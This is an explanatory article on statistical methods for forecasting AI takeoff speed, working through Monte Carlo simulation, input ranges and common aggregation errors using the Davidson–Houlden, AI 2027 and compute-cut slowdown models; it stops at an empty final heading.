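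Agreement between methods can also be weaker evidence than it looks. For a superhuman AI researcher (an AI that matches the best human researchers and is much faster and more numerous), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate speed-ups of 26x and 24x using two survey-based methods, and they find the match surprising. But both calculations use the same factor of 2.5 for replacing typical researchers with the best ones, which comes from a survey of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A third method gave 417x, but they put little weight on it, partly because it felt too high.

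The five estimates of 5x, 10x, 15x, 21x and 28x have a geometric mean of about 13x. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8x to err on the low side, reasoning that weaker AI will already have found many of the easy improvements.

### Analogy and guesswork: the limits of software

No data show how efficient AI software could eventually become, so Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a reference point. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume the first AI to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, which makes it four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

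They then list seven ways software might beat human learning, with a range for each. The largest, 10x to 100,000x, comes from applying a rule for training language models to the brain. The brain has far more connections than is optimal under that rule for the amount of data it learns from in a lifetime, so a smaller system with more data might learn the same things using much less compute. Better data might add 3x to 300x, and fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm 3x to 30x. Multiplying the seven ranges together gives about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain, which is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, gives a total of 6 to 16.

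Multiplying all the high ends together assumes that every gain is large. If the gains were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 80% of the totals would run from about 7 to 11 orders of magnitude. That is narrower than 4 to 14, but about a fifth of it lies above the cut at ten. But the seven ranges are guesses, and widening them would widen the range of totals.

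One reader objected, asking why the learning algorithm should have room for a 3x to 30x improvement, and not 300x or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain the answer. Davidson replied in the comments on the Forethought paper that he had asked various people how software might improve on the brain and by how much, and then had others review the results. He called it "totally fair" to say that the real uncertainty is much bigger than in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

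He disagreed that the estimate was uninformative. Ten orders of magnitude is far more than the efficiency gains researchers have measured in AI so far, which is some reason to doubt that progress would continue that long. That justifies putting less probability on large values, but not ruling out values above sixteen.

### Log-uniform ranges and hard bounds

Davidson and Houlden give the initial speed-up a log-uniform distribution, which assigns the same probability to every doubling. There are four doublings between 2 and 32, so 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32 each get 25%, and the median is 8. A uniform distribution over the same range would have a median of 17. The log-uniform distribution makes more sense for someone who is unsure of even a number's rough size. They also use a log-uniform distribution for r. For the limits of software, they spread probability evenly over orders of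 magnitude, which amounts to a log-uniform distribution over the efficiency gain itself.

A log-uniform distribution gives zero probability to values outside its range, so "2 to 32" is a 100% interval. The distribution's 80% interval is about 2.6 to 24. Someone who mistook 2 to 32 for an 80% interval would put 10% of the probability above 32, where Davidson and Houlden put none.

A hard bound on an input can also become a hard bound on the result. Davidson and Houlden cap their range at 16 orders of magnitude, although the evidence doesn't rule out a higher value. They treat each order of magnitude as a year of recent AI progress, so no run of their main model can contain more than 16 years' worth of that progress. They conclude that AI progress won't be 30 times faster over a year "absent a major paradigm shift", but their cap excluded that result before they ran the simulation.

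Hard bounds are appropriate where the values beyond them are impossible, such as negative durations. Elsewhere, a distribution that thins out gradually is safer.

### Lognormal ranges and the AI 2027 method

The usual choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is always positive, is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it, and has no upper limit. To build one from an 80% interval, a forecaster needs two numbers:

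median = √(lower × upper)

σ = ln(upper / lower) / 2.56

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. The 2.56 is the number of standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve, which each lie 1.28 from the middle. For a 90% interval, the figure is 3.29.

In the AI 2027 forecast, the human-only time is the time people would need without AI help. For the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval is 1.5 to 10 years. A lognormal with this interval has a median of √15, or 3.9 years, and a σ of ln(6.67)/2.56, or 0.74. It puts about 3% of its probability below one year and 1% above twenty, and its mean is 5.1 years.

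The interval combines three cases. There is a 25% chance that the missing skills need only new training environments, which would take 1 to 4 years. There is a 30% chance that those environments also need much more compute, and another 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem. Either of these would take 2 to 15 years. The remaining 15% is the chance that the first superhuman coder already has the skills. Combining the three cases directly gives an interval of about 1.4 to 12 or 13 years, so approximating them with a single curve cut off some of the upper end.

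To convert human-only time into calendar time, they divide it by how much AI speeds up research. The speed-up grows along the way, from 5x to 25x in the first stage, so they interpolate between the two values in a simulation. If the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each unit of work, it averages about 10x over that stage.

| Stage | Human-only time, with 80% interval | Speed-up at start and end | Average speed-up | Median calendar time |
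|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5, 25 | about 10 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25, 250 | about 64 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250, 2,000 | about 590 | 0.16 years |

The last column gives Kokotajlo and Lifland's own result, and dividing by the average speed-ups reproduces it. In the first row, the 15% chance of zero lowers the median human-only time from about 4 years to 3.3, and a tenth of that is 0.33 years.

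The 380 in the second row comes from a much narrower range. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers have accumulated 10 years of work by the time AI matches a typical researcher at an AI company, and that people would need 5 more years, with an interval of 1 to 25, to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher. Going from 10 years of accumulated work to 15 is 0.58 of a doubling. They assume the next stage takes twice as many doublings, which means going from 15 years to about 34, or 19 more. If the first stage takes 1 year, the next takes 2.3, and if the first takes 25, the next takes almost 400. The assumption about diminishing returns alone turns a range whose top is 25 times its bottom into one whose top is about 170 times its bottom. Before settling on a range, a forecaster should check what it implies later in the calculation.

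### Why ranges come out too narrow

A forecaster can do all this carefully and still choose ranges that are too narrow. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman asked people factual questions, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, and had them give ranges they believed had a certain chance, such as 80%, of containing the answer. The ranges contained the truth much less often than people expected, and some were only about 40% as wide as they should have been. On a bell curve, an 80% interval shrunk to 40% of its proper width contains the truth about 39% of the time.

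How people are asked for a range makes a large difference to how overconfident it is. Soll and Klayman found less overconfidence when they asked for the low and high ends separately than when they asked for a single range. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) asked epidemiologists and ecologists for a realistic low value, a high value and a best guess, and only then how confident they were that the range contained the truth. After the ranges were adjusted to 80% confidence, they contained the truth about 68% of the time, which was better than in earlier studies but still too seldom. *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) reduced overconfidence in 90% ranges by dividing all the possible answers into bins and asking for the probability of each.

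If takeoff forecasters are as overconfident as those experts, they should widen an 80% interval by almost 30% on the logarithmic scale, which would turn 1.5 to 10 years into roughly 1.1 to 13 years. But researchers could later check the quantities those experts estimated, and nobody has yet checked a takeoff forecast in that way.

A forecaster can also test whether an interval is wide enough by comparing it with other people's forecasts. For the first stage of takeoff, from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a median of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 0.95 years. Four forecasters working with FutureSearch, a forecasting company, give an aggregate median of 0.55 years and a 90th percentile of 2.1 years. Both groups answered the same question, so a forecaster with no strong reason to trust one over the other should use an interval wide enough to cover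 both forecasts.

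## Running the simulation and reading off the median and interval

Once every uncertain input has a range, the forecaster has to combine the ranges into a median and an interval for the result. Trying every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical. *What is Monte Carlo simulation?*, a guide from Vose Software, which makes risk-analysis tools, gives the example of nine inputs with three possible values each, which make nearly 20,000 combinations. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). With three values each, these parameters would make more than five quadrillion combinations.

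Monte Carlo simulation tries a random sample of the combinations of input values instead. More likely values come up more often, so the spread of the results reflects what the forecaster believes about the inputs.

### The procedure

1. Draw a value for each uncertain input. Software supplies a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and a formula converts it. For a log-uniform range of 2 to 32, the formula is 2 × 16^*u*, so *u* = 0.25 gives 4 and *u* = 0.5 gives 8.
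2. Run the model from start to finish with those values.
3. Write down the outcome as a single number, such as the years between two milestones.
4. Repeat this thousands of times with fresh draws, then sort the outcomes.
5. Read off the median, the interval and any threshold probabilities. With 10,000 runs, the 80% interval goes from about the 1,000th value to the 9,000th.

The forecaster also needs a rule for runs that never reach the end milestone. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 runs of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, but the takeoff durations he reports cover only the 89% of runs that reached full automation by 2100. His 10th percentile is therefore roughly the 890th shortest takeoff.

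The same sorted list of results gives an interval for any percentage, so a range is ambiguous unless its percentage is stated. For takeoff across the economy, the percentiles in *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page for Davidson's model, give a 60% interval of 1.2 to 7.6 years, an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, and a 98% interval of 0.3 to 28 years, all from the same runs.

Each column in Davidson's table of percentiles is sorted separately, so the values in a row need not come from the same run. The 10th-percentile row has full automation arriving in mid-2029 and a takeoff of 0.8 years, but the run with the 2029 date may have had a much longer takeoff.

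### How many runs are enough

Two forecasters who run the same model with the same ranges get slightly different answers because they draw different random numbers. This sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

Vose Software's *How many Monte Carlo samples are enough?* explains that the median stabilizes with fewer samples than the ends of the interval. The table below shows this for Davidson's median of 2.9 years and 90th percentile of 12.5 years. It assumes that the durations roughly follow a lognormal distribution, and gives the range in which each estimate would fall in about 95% of repeat simulations.

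| Number of runs | Median, in years | 90th percentile, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 9 to 21 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 to 3.2 | 11 to 14 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 12 to 13 |

The upper end of the interval is too noisy to be much use with 100 runs, but with 10,000 the noise is too small to matter for any decision. Vose Software also considers 10,000 runs enough for stable results in most project schedules.

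For a probability *P* estimated from *n* runs, the standard error is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*). If *P* is 57%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 0.5 with 10,000. Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought may show this noise. Its main results give a 57% chance of at least three years of progress within one year and an 18% chance of at least ten, while tables in the appendix give 56% and 17% for what appears to be the same model. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, so the difference doesn't matter.

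A million runs would fix the 57% to within about a tenth of a point, but they wouldn't make the ranges or equations behind it any more certain. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values. One such dispute is how far research can be split among many workers at once. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* includes a July 2026 report arguing that limits on this could delay a technological singularity (runaway acceleration) even after AI automates R&D.

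### Davidson and Houlden's equations

Davidson and Houlden's model is small enough to follow by hand. It tracks the level of software, *S*. Without the constants, the equations are:

research input = *L*^α × *C*^(1−α)

growth rate of software = (research input)^λ × *S*^(−β)

*L* is research labour and *C* is the compute available for experiments. The exponent α, with a median of 0.5, is the weight of labour relative to compute. The median of λ is 0.6, which is below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. The difficulty exponent β, with a median of 0.25, sets how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software improves.

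AI does all the research, so labour grows in proportion to software, while compute stays fixed. When software doubles, the extra labour multiplies the speed of progress by 2^(0.5 × 0.6), or 1.23, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^0.25, or 1.19. Progress is then about 3.5% faster, so at the median values the feedback loop only just outweighs the growing difficulty.

Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with two quantities. One is *p* = αλ, which gives the effect on speed of doubling the research labour at a stroke. The other is the returns to software research, *r* = αλ/β. Each doubling of software then changes the time needed for the next one:

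next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

At *r* = 1, every doubling takes equally long. With *p* at its median of 0.3, *r* = 2.4 makes each doubling 11% shorter than the last, and *r* = 0.6 makes each one 15% longer. These small changes compound over dozens of doublings.

The model also needs an initial doubling time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. They started from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They cut this to six months to allow for improvements made after pre-training, then halved it because a more capable AI is worth more than extra copies. If automation makes research *f* times faster, the first doubling takes 3/*f* months.

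*r* falls as software approaches its limits. If the limits are *D* doublings away, the model subtracts 1/*D* of the starting value of *r* after each doubling, so *r* reaches zero at the limits and progress stops. The model counts a year of overall progress as two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The median distance to the limits is 11 years of overall progress, or 88 doublings.

Here is the arithmetic for a single run with every input at its median, including an initial speed-up of 8:

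| Years of AI progress so far | Value of r | Length of the next doubling | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 9 days | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 0.98 | 9 days | 5.0 months |
| 3 | 0.87 | 10 days | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 0.76 | 14 days | 10.3 months |
| 5 | 0.65 | 27 days | 15 months |

The pace of progress rises by about a third, peaks after roughly two years' worth of progress, and then falls. At the end of the first calendar year, AI has made about 4.4 years of progress.

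For each run of their Monte Carlo simulation, Davidson and Houlden draw new values for *r*, *p*, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits, with *p* sampled log-uniformly between 0.15 and 0.6. They then count the runs in which some one-year period contains at least three years of progress, or at least ten, and do the same for four-month periods.

### Checking the headline by hand

A simplified calculation comes close to the main results. It assumes that research speeds up by a factor of *f* when AI takes over and then continues at that pace. Software contributes half of normal progress, so one year yields *f*/2 years of overall progress. Three years of progress in one year requires *f* = 6, and ten years requires *f* = 20.

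*f* is log-uniform from 2 to 32, so the chance of a speed-up of at least 6 is ln(32/6)/ln(16), or 60%. The chance of at least 20 is 17%. These percentages are calculated from Davidson and Houlden's inputs and don't appear in their paper. The table also includes the same calculation for the four-month periods.

| Progress | Within | Simulation | Speed-up needed at a constant pace | Chance of that speed-up (arithmetic) |
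|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 6 | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 20 | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 18 | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 60 | 0% |

The bottom two rows show that the result depends substantially on the other inputs as well as the initial speed-up, which is not clear from the top two rows alone. The simulation gives 41% where a constant pace gives 21%, and 12% where a constant pace makes the outcome impossible. Many runs must therefore accelerate well beyond their initial speed.

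Over a full year, acceleration in some runs offsets slowdown in others. In a run with the highest initial speed-up, 32, but with *r* at 0.6, a constant pace would give 16 years of progress in the year. The model gives less than three, because each doubling takes at least 15% longer than the last. In a run with an initial speed-up of 4, *r* at 2.4 and limits 16 years of progress away, a constant pace would give two years of progress, and the model gives about 14. The totals agree with the hand calculation because similar numbers of runs move above and below each threshold.

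One reader of the paper experimented with the model to see where the two headline probabilities come from. For the probability of three years of progress in one year, the reader found that *r* mattered somewhat more than the initial speed-up, though a high or low speed-up could decide the result when *r* was near 1. The gradual fall in *r* towards the limits lowered the probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The probability is slightly above 50% because the medians of both main inputs are slightly above the required values, at 8 against 6 for the speed-up and 1.2 against 1 for *r*.

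Whether a run reaches ten years of progress in one year depends on different inputs. When the reader removed the limits on software, the probability rose to about 60%, close to the chance that *r* is above 1. When the reader restored the limits and set *r* to its maximum of 3.6 in every run, the probability was again about 60%, which is the chance that the limits are more than ten years of progress away. Holding *r* constant until software hit the limits gave 33%, close to the 36% from multiplying these two chances. In the actual model *r* falls along the way, so both inputs must exceed these thresholds by some margin. The reader suggested limits at least 11 years away, which has a 50% chance, and *r* above 1.5, which has about a 40% chance. Multiplying these gives 20%.

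The reader's explanation of the 18% is much better than the one based on the hand calculation, because it can be used to predict what happens when someone changes the inputs. The initial speed-up moved this probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The close match between 17% and 18% is mostly a coincidence.

Davidson agreed with the reader's analysis and added a reason to be more sceptical about ten years of progress in one year. If *r* starts at 4 and the limits are 15 orders of magnitude away, the model keeps *r* above 1 for three quarters of the distance, or more than 11 orders of magnitude. He thought *r* might well fall below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude, in which case the model would overestimate how much rapid progress occurs.

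The hand calculation is still useful for testing how the chance of three years of progress in one year depends on the inputs. Centring the range for the initial speed-up on 13, the geometric mean of the five estimates, instead of 8 would raise that chance from 60% to 78%. The hand calculation can also test the assumption that software accounts for half of progress, which the simulation never varies. If the true share is a third, three years of progress requires a ninefold speed-up and the probability falls to 46%. If it is two thirds, the probability rises to 71%. A forecaster who isn't sure of the share should draw it at random in each run, along with the other inputs.

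### A run at median inputs

Forecasters often set every input to its median, run the model once and treat the result as the median forecast. Most takeoff models are too complicated for this to be reliable. It is safe if only one input is uncertain and raising it always pushes the result the same way, or if the model just multiplies independent inputs that each have a lognormal range.

Suppose a company has to solve two problems before takeoff is complete, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The company works on both at once, so takeoff lasts as long as the slower of the two. Five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one six-year problem, so the median takeoff lasts six years. Running the simulation once with both problems at their median gives two years, which is too short by a factor of three. Takeoff is that fast only when neither problem takes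 six years, which happens less than half the time.

A median run can also fail to show the most important possibility, a self-sustaining acceleration. In the AI Futures Model, a fast takeoff usually depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The AI Futures Project examined what would happen after full automation of AI research if only taste kept improving. With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, so the acceleration would not sustain itself. In the full simulation, however, the doublings got faster in 38% of runs.

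The run at Davidson and Houlden's medians has the opposite flaw. It reaches three years of progress in a little over seven months, which hides the fact that 43% of their runs don't get there within a year. A median run is good for showing how a model behaves over time, but a forecaster who publishes one should label it as a single run and take the headline numbers from the full set of runs.

### Adding the medians of stages

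Takeoff forecasts often divide the period into stages, but adding up the median length of each stage can give the wrong median for the whole period. In the example of the two problems, suppose the company can't start on the second until it has solved the first. The nine possible totals, in order, are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is seven years, while the two separate medians add up to four.

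The sum of the medians is too low because the possible delays are lopsided. A stage can run four years over its median but only one year under, so a slow stage outweighs a fast one. The same happens in the AI 2027 forecast, where the medians of the three stages add up to about nine months but the median for all three together is about one year.

A reader can make the same error in reverse by subtracting one median date from another, such as Davidson's dates for 20% and 100% automation. Lifland warned about this in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). His median date was around 2032 for an Automated Coder and around 2035 for TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the milestones was about 1.25 years. He explained that the later date comes from adding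 two distributions with long tails.

His dates for superintelligence show the same effect. On the podcast he put the median at about 2036, four years after his median date for the Automated Coder, but his median for the time between the two milestones was two years. A reader who estimated the length of takeoff by subtracting the published dates would get twice his actual median.

Adding the ends of intervals usually produces a range that is too wide. In the two-problem example, each problem has a one-in-three chance of taking six years, but the chance that both do is only one in nine. A forecaster who added the slow outcomes would treat 12 years as three times as likely as it is. Forecasters can avoid both mistakes by adding the stages within each run, then sorting the totals and reading off the percentiles.

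### Drawing linked inputs separately

The totals above assume that the two problems are independent. If both were hard for the same reason, such as a shortage of compute, a company that needed six years for one would probably need six years for the other. With a perfect link and the same ranges for each problem, the total can only be 2, 4 or 12 years. The median falls from seven years to four, and the chance of a 12-year takeoff rises from one in nine to one in three.

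In the AI Futures Model, the developers set parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding to correlate with parameters for how quickly it improves at research taste. Some parameters also affect how much AI speeds up research both before and after it automates coding. Runs in which AI reaches the coding milestones early therefore tend to have fast takeoffs.

The AI Futures Project measured the size of this effect in the December 2025 version, which Lifland and colleagues have since revised. It compared the runs with the AI 2027 forecast, in which each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. When only research taste improved, 17% of all runs sped up at least that quickly, compared with 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. The 35% figure is the relevant one for a company or government planning for a superhuman coder in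 2027, and drawing every input separately would have hidden much of the difference.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the correlation was right. Part of him thought that takeoff should be extremely fast if the key milestones come late, because companies would have built up vast amounts of compute by then. The first methods to reach the milestones would also probably use compute inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. If this is right, the 35% would be too high.

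The direction of the link also affects the range of dates for superintelligence. The range widens if early starts go with fast takeoffs, and narrows if late starts do, because the differences then partly cancel. A forecaster can therefore give the right intervals for the start date and takeoff duration but the wrong interval for the end date by getting the link wrong.

Davidson and Houlden faced a different version of the problem. Two of their inputs, *p* and *r*, both contain αλ, but the simulation draws *p* and *r* independently. An objection in Forethought's appendix is that the forecaster should draw αλ and β instead, since these are more basic.

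The choice can make a large difference to an individual run. Suppose a run draws *p* = 0.6, twice the median. If *r* stays at 1.2, β must be 0.5, and each doubling of software makes progress about 7% faster. If β stays at 0.25, *r* rises to 2.4 and each doubling makes progress 27% faster. Davidson and Houlden defend their procedure by arguing that their best evidence is about *r* itself. If researchers know *r* fairly well, a higher αλ is a reason to think that β is higher too. They don't expect a more sophisticated procedure to change the main results much, and they consider uncertainty about the parameter values far more important.

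Their defence is reasonable and suggests a rule for other models. The forecaster should draw a value independently for each quantity that has its own evidence, and calculate the rest from those values. Four inputs form only six pairs, but 33 form 528, which is too many to estimate a correlation for each. A practical compromise is to pick the few pairs most likely to share a cause, run the simulation with and without a correlation within each pair, and report both intervals if they differ noticeably.

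## Worked example: how much a tenfold compute cut slows takeoff

The July 2026 forecaster simulated a modified AI Futures Model and estimated a median slowdown of about 6x, with an 80% interval of 3.5x to 8x. The forecaster also derived an approximate formula for the slowdown that needs only two inputs. Readers can use the formula to check the median by hand and to see how much of the interval's narrowness comes from evidence and how much from the model's structure.

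In the estimate, a "frozen company" stops adding compute and staff once its AI reaches some level of capability. At the same level, an otherwise identical "cut company" drops permanently to a tenth of its compute, with the cut spread evenly over experiments, automated researchers and training. The slowdown factor *N* is the time the cut company takes to reach some higher level divided by the time the frozen company takes.

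### The two equations

Effective compute, *E*, builds up as the company trains its models:

yearly addition to *E* = *T* × *S*

*T* is the training compute the company spends in a year, and *S* is the efficiency of its software compared with 2025.

Software improves according to the same kind of law as in Davidson and Houlden's model, where β is the difficulty exponent:

growth rate of *S* = research effort / *S*^β

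*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also uses this growth law and describes it as common in the macroeconomics of innovation.

The remaining input is ζ (zeta), the elasticity of research effort to experiment compute. If experiment compute falls tenfold, research effort falls by a factor of 10^ζ. In the AI Futures Model, a tenfold increase in experiment compute at today's margin raises research effort about 2.5 times, so ζ is about 0.4. Human and AI labour also contribute to research effort, but the forecaster leaves them out of the formula because research effort depends almost entirely on experiment compute during takeoff.

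### Why the forecaster treats training compute as a flow

Most takeoff models calculate effective compute differently. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, both multiply software efficiency by training compute. The AI Futures Model originally did the same. In the forecaster's account, training compute in these models is a stock (everything the company has ever spent on training), while *T* is a flow (what it spends per year).

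The choice between the two methods matters a great deal when compute drops suddenly, but hardly at all while compute and software both grow at steady rates, because both methods then give the same growth in effective compute. Suppose a company has used 100 units of compute for training with software of efficiency 1, so its effective compute is 100. It uses another 100 units each year. Its researchers then double the efficiency of its software.

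If effective compute is stock times efficiency, it doubles to 200 as soon as the researchers finish, as though the new algorithm had improved training runs from years ago. If it instead accumulates from a flow, the company benefits only by training with the new software. Fifty units of training at efficiency 2 add the missing 100, which takes six months at the full budget and five years at a tenth of it.

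A forecaster who keeps the stock method can represent the cut in two ways, and neither works well:

- **Cut the stock tenfold.** The company's effective compute falls from 100 to 10 overnight, as if it had deleted its best model and had to retrain on a smaller budget. In reality it would keep the model, could go on training it, and would use it for research. This version overestimates the slowdown.
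- **Keep the stock and let it grow more slowly.** The company still gets the full benefit of each software improvement at once, without paying for the training. The forecaster reckons that the cut would then slow progress by only about half or less. This version underestimates the slowdown.

The flow method avoids both errors because the company keeps what it has already trained but adds to it at a tenth of the rate.

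### Why progress drops tenfold, then partly recovers

The growth rate of effective compute is the yearly addition divided by the amount the company already has:

growth rate of *E* = *T* × *S* / *E*

On the day of the cut, *T* falls to a tenth of its previous value while *S* and *E* stay the same, so AI progress immediately becomes ten times slower.

Software research slows less, because research effort falls by less than the compute it uses. Suppose the frozen company's software and effective compute were both growing tenfold a year, roughly the forecaster's figure for current software progress. With ζ at 0.4, the cut company's software still grows about 2.5-fold in the first year, while its effective compute initially grows at only 26% a year.

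Because software is growing faster than effective compute, *S*/*E* rises, and the growth rate of effective compute rises with it. The recovery ends when software and effective compute grow at the same rate. After that, the cut company progresses more slowly than the frozen company, but by less than a factor of ten.

### Deriving the slowdown

The derivation below reconstructs the forecaster's formula from these assumptions. It compares the two companies at the same level of effective compute, which they reach on different dates.

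1. The cut company takes longer to get to any given level of capability, and its researchers keep working in the meantime. By the time it gets there it has better software than the frozen company had at that level. Call its advantage *k*.
2. The cut company has a tenth of the training compute and *k* times the software efficiency. Its effective compute therefore grows 10/*k* times more slowly. This is the slowdown factor, so *N* = 10/*k* and *k* = 10/*N*.
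3. The cut company's research effort is 10^ζ times smaller, and its better software makes further improvements *k*^β times harder to find. Its software therefore grows 10^ζ × *k*^β times more slowly.
4. Once the recovery is over, software and effective compute grow at the same rate in each company, so the slowdowns in steps 2 and 3 must be equal: *N* = 10^ζ × (10/*N*)^β.

Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = 10^((ζ + β)/(1 + β))

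The reconstructed formula matches the two extreme cases the forecaster describes. If β is very large, improving software further is almost impossible, so the company whose compute was cut gets no useful software advantage from its extra time, and *N* approaches the full 10. If β is close to zero, better software is no harder to improve, and *N* equals the fall in research effort, 10^ζ.

The formula doesn't include how much AI speeds up research. At a given level of capability, AI is equally good at choosing experiments in both companies, so it multiplies their research effort by the same amount and cancels out of the ratio. AI's skill at choosing experiments is one of the main uncertainties about how long takeoff lasts, but it has little effect on the slowdown factor.

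### Why the interval is narrow

With ζ fixed at 0.4, the arithmetic gives these slowdowns:

| β | Exponent | *N* |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.32 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 | 0.78 | 6 |
| 5.2 | 0.90 | 8 |
| Very large | 1 | 10 |

The middle three values of β are illustrations, chosen to give the median and the ends of the July 2026 interval. The formula strongly compresses uncertainty about β. The highest of the three values is 16 times the lowest, but the slowdown rises by a factor of only 2.3. No value of β can take *N* below 2.5 or above 10.

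A forecaster who knew almost nothing about β, and gave it a log-uniform distribution from 0.01 to 100, would still get a median slowdown of 5x, with an 80% interval of 2.6x to 9.7x. This fairly narrow interval makes the estimate look well supported, although it contains no information about how quickly software gets harder to improve.

The share of the possible range that an interval rules out is a fairer measure of what the forecaster knows. On a logarithmic scale, 3.5x to 8x covers about 60% of the range from 2.5x to 10x. Someone who spread their belief evenly on this scale would have an 80% interval covering 80% of the range. The forecaster's evidence therefore narrowed the interval somewhat, but most of its apparent precision comes from the limits of the range.

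A duration has no such limits. In their AI 2027 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a superhuman coder in March 2027 and give an 80% interval for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The top of that interval is at least 290 times as far from the start date as the bottom. The two forecasts rest on similar guesses about research, but the slowdown factor is much less sensitive to them, so its narrower interval doesn't show that the compute-cut forecaster knows much more about takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland do.

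The upper limit of 10 also has a justification outside the model. With a tenth of the chips, a company could do one year's computing in ten years, so it could always follow its original plan at a tenth of the speed. This is only roughly true, because some training runs might need more memory than the remaining chips have. On the other hand, human researchers would have ten times as long to think about each experiment.

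The lower limit is less certain because it depends on ζ. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll about working with a tenth of the compute, the median answer was 60% of current speed, which implies a ζ of 0.22 and a lower limit of 1.7x. Their adjusted figure of 40% implies a ζ of 0.4 and a lower limit of 2.5x.

### What the simulation found

With every parameter in the modified AI Futures Model at its median, the slowdown ranged from 5.2x to about 6x, depending on how capable the AI was when the cut came. Uncertainty about the parameters therefore matters much more than when during takeoff the company loses its compute.

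A β of 1.7 reproduces the 6x median in the table above, but the AI Futures Model's value is probably much lower. A footnote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that at median parameters each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, using the formula 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1). Doublings get longer when the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's research taste improves, so 0.315 appears to be β and 0.248 the rate at which taste improves.

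The slowdown is still close to 6x because research depends more on compute during takeoff than it does now. Today a shortage of coding labour limits how much extra experiment compute helps. Once AI supplies abundant coding labour, compute becomes the main constraint. In the AI Futures Model, additional coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold. A reader's summary in the comments on the December 2025 version gives the exponent on experiment compute as 0.65. A tenfold compute cut therefore reduces research effort about 4.5-fold when labour is abundant, compared with 2.5-fold today.

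With ζ at 0.65 and β at 0.315, the formula gives 5.4x, which is within the simulation's range of 5.2x to 6x. The project has revised the model since December 2025, so this comparison is a plausibility check on the reconstruction, not an exact replication.

The formula also leaves out the period just after the cut, when progress is slower than it later becomes. The table below includes this period, using the same two values and assuming that the frozen company progresses at a steady pace. All the figures are calculated from the two equations.

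| Growth in effective compute since the cut | Slowdown at that point | Average slowdown since the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10x | – |
| 2x | 6.6x | 7.8x |
| 10x | 5.5x | 6.4x |
| 10,000x | 5.4x | 5.7x |

Most of the recovery happens while effective compute grows by the first factor of ten, so the formula is a good approximation for a long takeoff. It gives too low a figure for a short one, such as the step between two neighbouring milestones, because the company whose compute was cut spends much of that time recovering.

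The change in ζ also helps explain why an earlier cut has a smaller effect. When the forecaster simulated a cut two years before an Automated Coder, the median slowdown fell to about 5x. Human coders still do some of the work at that point, so research effort depends less on compute. The forecaster also warned that ζ might not stay constant over a tenfold change in compute if the cut came today, which makes the formula less reliable for an early cut.

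In a separate forum discussion, one participant roughly estimated that three times the compute would make the later stages of an intelligence explosion two to three times faster. If the same relationship held for a tenfold change in compute, the speed of those stages would change by a factor of 4.3 to 10, which is broadly consistent with the simulation.

### Which inputs widen the interval

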